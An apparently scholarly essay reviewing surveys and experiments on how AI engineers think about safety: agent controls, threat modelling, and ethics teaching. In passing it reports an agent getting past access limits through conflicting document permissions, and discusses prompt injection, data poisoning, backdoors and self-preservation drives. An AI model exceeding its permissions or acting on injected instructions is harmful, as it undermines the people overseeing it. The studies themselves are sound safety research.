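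Respondents reported much more control over AI agents. To manage them, 73% used human approval, 60% limited the tools an agent could use, and 40% ran agents in sandboxes. About a third tested an agent's planned action before allowing it. Only 3% relied mostly on instructions in the prompt.

The controls matter because agents now do more. Among teams using agents, the share that let them write data, including changing records in other systems, rose from 52% in the 2025 survey to 89% in 2026. The surveys had different respondents, which may explain some of the increase. In 2026, 61% of all respondents gave agents write access with human approval and 24% gave it without. The survey doesn't distinguish agents that issue refunds without approval from those that only save drafts.

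Requiring approval and restricting permissions can limit the damage from an agent's mistake, whatever caused it, so engineers who use these controls are doing safety work even if they don't monitor anything they call safety. But the survey doesn't show how well the controls work, and Yaron calls them "blunt instruments" and compares using them to managing an intern.

Permissions also do little to stop an agent from acting on false information when the action itself is allowed. In the firm's own report on the survey, 61% of respondents said agents failed or frustrated them most by hallucinating.

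*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why teams choose these controls. The researchers interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and analysed survey responses about 86 agents in use or in pilot projects. The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and expected that restricting an agent's design would also make it secure. Six teams made their agents read-only. Three ran them in sandboxes, and one built a software layer that hid the production system from the agent. Another gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when documents had conflicting permissions.

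In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent also took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Just over half of the systems served the company's own employees, who can spot a mistake more easily than customers can.

Restricting an agent to make it more reliable also protects people, but the protection may not last. A team that makes its agent read-only because the model makes too many mistakes has a reason to remove the restriction when a better model comes out. In Yaron's later survey, only 9% of respondents described their agents as read-only. If a team never recorded that the restriction also prevented fraud, nobody may think to add another safeguard against fraud when removing it.

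Pan and colleagues also asked which kind of challenge was hardest. About 38% chose technical performance, which included reliability, and 3% chose transparency and governance, which included bias and accountability. Only 29 people answered, so the 3% was one person. The categories also grouped security with testing and connecting to older systems, so the ranking is weak evidence of how these teams regard safety.

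Evaluation and monitoring appear less common in *AI Engineering & LLMs*, a survey by DataTalks.Club, the online community whose roadmap leaves safety tests until its last stage. Of its respondents, 31% said they did not evaluate the outputs of their AI systems and 41% used no monitoring tools. In Yaron's survey, only 11% had no formal evaluation process and 5% had no systematic monitoring. The most common challenge in the DataTalks.Club survey was evaluation and reliability, at 79%, ahead of security and privacy at 52%.

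According to DataTalks.Club's *Respondent Demographics*, only 79 people took part, and 43% of them were building applications on language models, so some of these percentages may describe about 34 people. Data engineers were the largest group, and most respondents worked at big companies, whereas Yaron's sample had many founders of small companies. Results from volunteer surveys can evidently differ by 20 or 30 percentage points depending on whose followers see the link.

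### What they leave out

Researchers asked practitioners about attacks on machine learning before most companies used language models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that they lacked the tools to protect their systems, detect attacks and respond to them.

In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) asked 15 practitioners at small European companies to draw a machine learning project and mark where an attack could happen. The study was about how practitioners think about attacks that exploit the way a model learns or responds, such as slipping misleading examples into its training data.

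Five of the 15 did not mention any such attack until the interviewers asked. Others confused the attacks with ordinary computer security threats. When the interviewers asked about backdoors in models, one participant thought of malicious Python modules. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to carry them out. A participant in healthcare said of fooling his company's model, "I'm not sure what the benefit is." Four put the responsibility elsewhere, including one who called it a "concern of the other teams". Widder and Nafus's participants did much the same with ethical harms.

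Their doubts had some basis, since such attacks seem to have been rare at the time. One participant had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud, though the criminals probably didn't know that researchers had a name for what they were doing. Most practitioners described a whole workflow, often with several models, while academic papers usually studied one model in isolation. An engineer who thinks about the whole workflow is better placed to notice that the danger lies in what the payment software lets the model do.

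Prompt injection is now a standard topic in roadmaps and exams, but it can still surprise working developers. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a small company whose software reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. One of its developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services.

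The study's main purpose was to test three threat modelling methods designed for AI. An analyst using such a method typically draws how data moves through a system, then checks which known attacks apply to each part. The researchers did this themselves and compared the results with a list of the ten main risks to language model applications, published by OWASP, a software security organisation. Nine of the ten risks were relevant to the company's system.

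Two of the methods found four of the nine: prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and requests that use too much computing power. The other method found all of these except prompt injection. None identified misinformation, weaknesses in software and models from suppliers, or "excessive agency", which means giving a model more freedom to act than is safe. Someone applying these methods to the refund assistant might well spot the risk of a customer hiding instructions in a message but miss the risk of allowing the assistant to pay out $500.

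This gap is serious because an engineer could follow a published method carefully and still produce a narrow threat model. Khlaaf's complaint that threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings seems to apply here, since the methods did best on attacks from outside. But the researchers tried the methods on only one system. They also counted a risk as found only when it clearly matched OWASP's list, and other analysts might have counted more.

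There is less evidence about alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics and one in six worked in industry, so the results represent researchers better than people who build products. Roughly one in ten of those invited replied.

A third of the sample had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who said they knew it fairly well or well.)

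Unfamiliarity with a term is weak evidence that someone ignores the danger it describes. About 43% of respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory. Just over half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some evidently accepted much of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. And 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

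People in industry agreed more than safety researchers that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. An engineer who thinks this has little reason to include the model's own goals in a threat model. But fewer than 20 people from industry took part, and their views on future AI don't show what they would check in a product today.

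### Rival explanations

Critics blame engineers' narrow threat models on their training. Engineers might also overlook dangers because they are short of time, have no guidance, can't examine the model or work for employers who reward other things. If one of these is the main cause, better courses would help less than critics hope.

Gao and colleagues' survey can't settle this, because a majority of respondents agreed with each explanation it listed. Gaps in technical knowledge were a challenge for 86% of them, staff shortages for 83%, unclear policies for 79%, lack of money and time for 74%, and the trade-off between performance and preventing failures for 64%. Staff shortages can also frustrate an engineer without affecting which dangers she thinks of.

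Limited access to the model is the easiest explanation to test against what engineers say. It doesn't seem to stop them from worrying, since almost all of Gao and colleagues' respondents cared about pretraining data, which application developers usually can't change. Limited access could explain why they don't check that data, but not why a threat model would leave out an agent's permissions, which the developer sets.

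Lack of time may explain shallow testing, but it doesn't explain the weak early checks very well. Far more interviewees described testing a model than reading what its provider had published about it, though reading usually takes less time than building a set of tests. They may have had little to read, since poor documentation of models and datasets tied with staff shortages for the highest average score among the challenges.

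There is better evidence that guidance is missing. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees could not use any "untrusted third-party library", but nobody had defined "untrusted", so his team sometimes had to decide for itself. Another interviewee's company required datasets to be encrypted before transfer, while a participant in a small team had only a verbal agreement to keep devices with sensitive data in the office. Some existing guidance is also too narrow if published threat modelling methods miss excessive agency.

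Developers sometimes make up their own rules for programming with AI assistants. Some participants in the study *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) restricted what the assistant could do, reviewed its changes one at a time, or asked it about remaining security problems once the code worked. These habits helped them, but less experienced participants mostly had none. This could reflect a lack of guidance or, equally, a lack of training, because a course could have taught the same habits.

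Employers' priorities also affect whether practitioners defend machine learning systems. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, identified three main barriers. Companies gave practitioners little motivation or security training, practitioners couldn't assess their own risk, and organisational goals favoured other work. Motivation and training are hard to separate in practice, since a company that doesn't value security is unlikely to pay for courses on it.

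Bieringer and colleagues' participants reported similar priorities. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said performance was one of their company's goals for AI, while seven named privacy, six security and four fairness. Several brought up the EU's data protection law before the interviewers had asked about attacks on privacy. The banking participant in Gao and colleagues' study said customers made privacy a priority. Laws and customers can apparently lead engineers to think about a danger that their courses may never have covered.

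The evidence on training is mixed. Bieringer and colleagues found no strong link between education and understanding of attacks on machine learning. One participant who claimed to know the subject well described poisoning wrongly, while another with no security training correctly explained how to copy a model by sending it 100,000 images. The study had only 15 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

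*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a quantitative survey, found that prior knowledge influenced which threats people perceived. The number of defences a company had depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target. This tentatively suggests that training affects what engineers notice, while circumstances affect what their employers do about it. If so, an engineer who took a better course could recognise excessive permissions as a danger but work for a company that won't fix them until it loses money.

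Even the link between knowledge and perceived threats may not be a result of teaching, because people who already worry about attacks are more likely to read about them. Field's results have the same problem. Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the safety researchers in the sample probably account for some of it.

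Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random, which avoids this problem. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards more concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes, and Field measured opinions about AI risk, not whether participants got better at finding hazards in a design.

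## Whether teaching and task wording change what engineers look for

No published experiment seems to have presented safety to AI developers in different ways and then compared the threat models they wrote. The evidence on whether presenting safety as an add-on narrows engineers' judgement is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from studies that asked some programmers but not others to write secure code, and from studies that asked students about ethics before and after a course.

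### Asking for secure code

A well-built website stores only a hash of each user's password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. A thief who copies the database then can't simply read the passwords. Because this precaution is basic, it is a useful test of whether programmers think of security without a reminder.

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova et al., 2017) studied 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn, and *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova et al., 2018) extended the sample to 40. Each student had eight hours to build the registration system for a university social network. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of programming tools. Of the 20 students told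 to store passwords securely, 14 tried to protect them and 12 succeeded, while two of the other 20 tried and neither succeeded.

Ignorance explains only part of this gap. Eight of the 20 uninstructed students said they hadn't known that hashing was important. Others said that security wasn't part of the task or that getting the program to work came first. Students also misjudged what they would have done without instructions. Nine of the 14 instructed students who believed they had stored passwords securely said they would have done so unasked, which is hard to reconcile with the uninstructed students' results.

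At least half of the 40 students had taken a security course, and the researchers found no clear link between taking one and writing secure code. This is weak evidence against courses because the sample was small. The results were compatible with anything from a 70% cut in the odds of a secure solution to a sevenfold increase.

Many of the students whose code was insecure said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up with a site for sharing sports photos. They hired 43 freelance developers and excluded one who suspected a study. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers given the security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with four of the 21 without it, a slightly smaller gap than among the students.

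The instruction didn't make up for gaps in the freelancers' knowledge. Eight freelancers, four from each group, used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different set of characters, so anyone can reverse it. One of them said it was "very tough to decrypt". The researchers also counted any hash as secure, including outdated ones that attackers can crack quickly.

The field study has a weakness that the laboratory study avoids. The researchers assigned the job descriptions at random, but freelancers could turn the job down. The researchers reported that 25 of 51 freelancers accepted when the description mentioned security, compared with 23 of 32 when it didn't. If the less confident freelancers declined when they saw security mentioned, the group that saw it would have looked better even if the wording had no effect.

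A request can improve security without mentioning it. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers stored passwords slightly more securely if they were asked to write a specification first. Only 38% of developers remembered to hash the passwords at all.

AI assistants, at least those of 2023 and 2024, haven't made it unnecessary to ask for secure password storage. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, gave the task to 80 freelancers in four groups of 20. One group was told to store passwords securely, another to use an AI assistant, a third to do both, and the last got no extra instruction. Of the 40 freelancers without the security instruction, 32 first submitted a program that stored readable passwords, compared with nine of the 40 who had it.

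The same team watched 21 students do the task in a laboratory. One asked ChatGPT for help with a related problem and followed all of its suggestions except the one to use a good hashing method. The student later said they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company. Current coding assistants write whole programs and may hash passwords without being asked, so a repeat of the study could turn out differently. But a developer can still ignore advice about security if nobody has told her it is required.

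### From passwords to AI products

These experiments support part of the critics' case. Programmers tend to treat whatever the task leaves out as someone else's concern, much as Widder and Nafus's participants did with ethical harms. A company that orders a refund assistant without mentioning safety should not count on its engineers to bring it up.

However, the instruction in these studies specified what to protect. If someone told the refund assistant's developer that refunds above $100 need approval, she would probably add the check. The studies don't show that she would think of permissions if her manager only told her to "make it safe", or if her course had covered safety in week 3 instead of week 10. Password storage also has well-known solutions. Every student in the Bonn experiments who protected the passwords copied code from the internet to do it, and there is no comparable snippet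 for an assistant that has learned the wrong goal.

One large randomised trial, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), did involve people who build AI. It recruited about 400 machine learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from details on a job application. One group had representative training data, while the other three had data that didn't represent the population properly. Of those three, one got no further help, one got a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a jargon-free paper on how to correct the data.

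Better data did the most to reduce bias. The reminder improved accuracy, but mainly by making the predictions less erratic, not less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. But most of those given the paper didn't follow its advice, and the models from that group were worse than those from engineers who had only read the reminder.

These results are a reason to doubt that a short lesson will fix a product. The reminder, which resembles a single lecture telling students that bias exists, left the bias largely in place. The paper given to engineers resembles a lecture that also explains the remedy, and it worked for the minority who understood it. Those engineers may already have been better at the job, since understanding wasn't randomly assigned. Cowgill and colleagues measured the finished models, so an engineer who noticed the bias but couldn't correct it would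 look the same as one who never noticed it.

### Helping people list more dangers

Other researchers have measured which harms people can name, a measure closer to a threat model. The tool Farsight works inside the software people use to write prompts. It reads the prompt, shows news stories about similar AI incidents, and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool with 42 people who build prototypes with language models. Participants listed possible harms before and after using an assigned tool. After using Farsight, they were better at finding harms on their own and thought more about the product's users and about effects beyond the immediate ones.

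Farsight comes closest to the missing experiment on whether teaching and task wording change what engineers look for. It changed the information developers saw about harms, then asked them to look for harms without the tool. They improved, but their second attempt came soon after the first, so practice and recently seen examples could explain some of the improvement. The study can't show whether the habit of looking for harms lasts after developers stop using the tool.

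While designing Farsight, the team also interviewed ten Google employees. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing prompts, and none of the other six did. Critics would expect this difference, though self-selection could also explain it.

Stories can also broaden the range of harms people name. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared three groups and sorted the harms they named into 17 types. In the control group, damage to health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy made up 79% of the answers. People who used stories spread their answers more widely, especially if they also discussed the stories. Only the discussion group named cultural harms, political harms and violence aided by technology.

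The researchers measured how widely the answers were spread across 17 types of harm using Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each type's share of the answers. Entropy is zero if every answer is of one type and about 4.1 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17. The control group scored 2.33, the group with stories alone 2.93 and the discussion group 3.70. These scores correspond to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types. A group that writes more answers will tend to cover more types, so the number of answers could explain part of the difference. A list that covers more types also isn't necessarily better, because it can still leave out the harm most likely to happen.

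Documents can have a similar effect. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) had machine learning engineers think aloud while they worked with an unfamiliar facial recognition dataset. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one. They may have learned from the datasheet to look for such problems, or the information in it may simply have made the problems visible.

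*Integrating ethics within machine learning courses* (Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues, 2019) leaves the same uncertainty. It draws on earlier research to develop a set of ethical questions for people to answer about a machine learning project. In a pilot with 85 students, the questions helped them identify and explain the main ethical issues in their own projects. Students will naturally find more issues with a list of questions than without one, so the pilot is better evidence that the questions help while people are using them than that students will remember them at their first job.

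Checklists may still be useful. A shop could give its developer one on the day she designs the refund assistant. The results suggest that a reminder at work could achieve some of what critics want from courses.

### What ethics teaching changes

The most detailed course evaluation here is *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025), which covers a graduate machine learning class at the University of Colorado Boulder in spring 2024. The class included ethics throughout the term. In the first assignment, students predicted breast cancer survival and looked for bias between social groups. The neural networks unit included a lecture on explaining a model's decisions. For the final project, students built a system to detect depression from speech, tested whether it leaked private information, and tried ways to reduce its bias.

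Students could earn bonus points by completing a survey in the first and last weeks. They rated 28 statements about ethical AI from −3 to +3 and answered three essay questions. One question was about a technology company that would interview only the ten job candidates its algorithm ranked highest. Students had to say what concerned them about the system's design and use.

The students' attitudes didn't change significantly. Agreement that designers should attend to ethics was already about 2.5 out of 3 at the start, so it had little room to rise. But their essays became more thorough. The researchers scored the discussion of each concern from 0 for no mention to 3 for a complex analysis, and the average rose from 1.40 to 1.60. The number of themes students raised barely changed, from 1.69 to 1.74.

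Students explained their concerns somewhat better but didn't raise noticeably more kinds of concern, and the lack of new kinds matters more for threat models. The researchers dropped fairness from the analysis because they couldn't agree on how to score it, so the results may understate students' progress on a subject the course emphasised.

The study also had no comparison group. Of the 86 students who received the survey, 38 answered it the first time, 66 the second time, and only 33 both times. Those 33 also improved on average, so a change in who replied can't explain the whole gain. They might have improved because they had seen the questions before or had spent a term studying machine learning. The researchers also couldn't rule out that students had used an AI tool to write the second set of essays.

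Other evaluations rely more on what students say about themselves. Horton and colleagues (2022) reported in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* that ethics modules increased students' interest in the subject and their confidence in dealing with it. The survey at the end of the Japanese safety course also recorded students' own views of their progress. Confidence is weak evidence of skill, since several of the freelancers who used Base64 were confident too.

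Attitudes, knowledge and finished work evidently don't change together. The Colorado students' views stayed the same while their explanations improved. Many of the Bonn students knew about secure storage or could find out how to do it, but didn't implement it until somebody asked. In the bias trial, most engineers who received the right technical advice didn't use it. An evaluation that measures only one of the three could easily miss an effect on another, or show an improvement that never reaches a product.

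### What happens over a whole degree

A module lasting a few hours may have little influence compared with several years of engineering education. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, followed students at four US colleges and found that their concern for public welfare fell during their degrees. They came to place less importance on professional and ethical responsibility, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social awareness.

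Cech attributes this to a culture in engineering programmes that treats such questions as separate from real technical work. In her data, students' concern was related to how much their programmes emphasised these questions. This fits the critics' account well, because students can learn what counts as engineering from what teachers grade and praise, even if the syllabus includes a final week on these questions.

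Cech followed students over time, so selection is a weaker explanation for the fall than it would be for a difference between two separate groups. It could still contribute if the most concerned students left engineering or stopped answering. It could also explain the link with programmes' emphases, because students who care about public welfare may choose colleges that emphasise it.

The wider culture is harder to rule out as a cause. Students get older, take on debt and start looking for jobs during the same years, and any of these could make them care less about abstract duties. Following students in other subjects at the same colleges would help separate these influences from the effect of the engineering curriculum. Cech's students also trained in engineering generally, well before "AI engineer" was a common job title. Someone who cares less about public welfare may still be good at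 spotting a badly set permission if her employer asks her to look for one.

### How far the studies support cause and effect

The table ranks the main studies by how well they show that an intervention caused a change. A high rank doesn't mean a study is relevant to AI safety, and the studies with the strongest designs mostly measured something other than threat models.

| Study | Comparison | Main confounder or limit |
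|---|---|---|
| Cowgill and colleagues | Random assignment, about 400 engineers | Measured bias in finished models, not dangers noticed |
| Yardim and colleagues | Random assignment, 80 freelancers | Participants knew it was a study; the instruction named the hazard |
| Naiakshina and colleagues, laboratory | Random assignment, 40 students | As above, with students from one university |
| Naiakshina and colleagues, field | Random assignment, 42 freelancers analysed | More people declined the job when it mentioned security |
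| Wang and colleagues | Before and after an assigned tool, 42 prototype builders | Practice and fresh examples |
| Boyd | Engineers with and without a datasheet | The datasheet supplied information as well as a reminder |
| Jayapal and colleagues | Before and after a course, 33 students in both surveys | No comparison group; repeated questions |
| Saltz and colleagues | Pilot with 85 students | The questions themselves pointed to the issues |
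| Horton and colleagues | Surveys of students on ethics modules | Students judged themselves |
| Cech | Same students over several years | Ageing, the job market and students who dropped out |

The table gives fairly strong evidence that a specific request changes what programmers build, and moderate evidence that help during a task changes which harms people name. The evidence that a course has a lasting effect on either is weak, mainly because hardly anyone has tested students months later on a design they hadn't seen before.

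### Adding safety or moving it

Nearly all of these studies compare some attention to safety or ethics with less or none, so they can't show whether its placement matters. Even if a safety lesson improved threat models, it might work as well in the last week as in the first. The Colorado course spread ethics through the term, but no parallel class covered the same material in one final lecture.

Yardim and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether the timing of a security request matters. When freelancers submitted a program that stored readable passwords, the researchers asked them to make it secure and let them revise it. Freelancers who had no security instruction at the start therefore received the request late, if they needed it, and their final programs averaged 5.2 out of 7. The group instructed from the start averaged 4.0 on first submissions and 4.6 after some members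 also received the late request. Among freelancers who had to use AI assistants, final programs averaged 3.4 with the late request, compared with 3.3 for first submissions from those instructed at the start.

So asking late worked about as well as asking early, and possibly better. That counts against a simple version of the critics' claim, but password storage is easy to change late, because a programmer can replace the few lines that handle it without touching the rest of the site. In the 2019 field study, freelancers typically needed about three hours to do it, and one finished in ten minutes. The developer of the refund assistant could add a profanity filter almost as easily. But if the shop has already cut its returns staff because the assistant approves refunds, removing the assistant's power to approve them would be much harder.

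The late request also had advantages over a late lecture, because it came from someone who had inspected the program and found a particular fault, and it reached developers who already had working code to improve. Even so, six of the 41 freelancers who received it didn't submit a new version. Several of them believed their passwords were already protected.

A university could test placement by randomly assigning students to have the same safety lessons at the start or the end of a course, then asking both groups to find the dangers in a new product. A test in the final week would favour late placement because those students would remember the lessons better, even if the placement made no difference to how they design products. Testing both groups six months after the course would reduce that advantage, and by then some of the students would be working as engineers.
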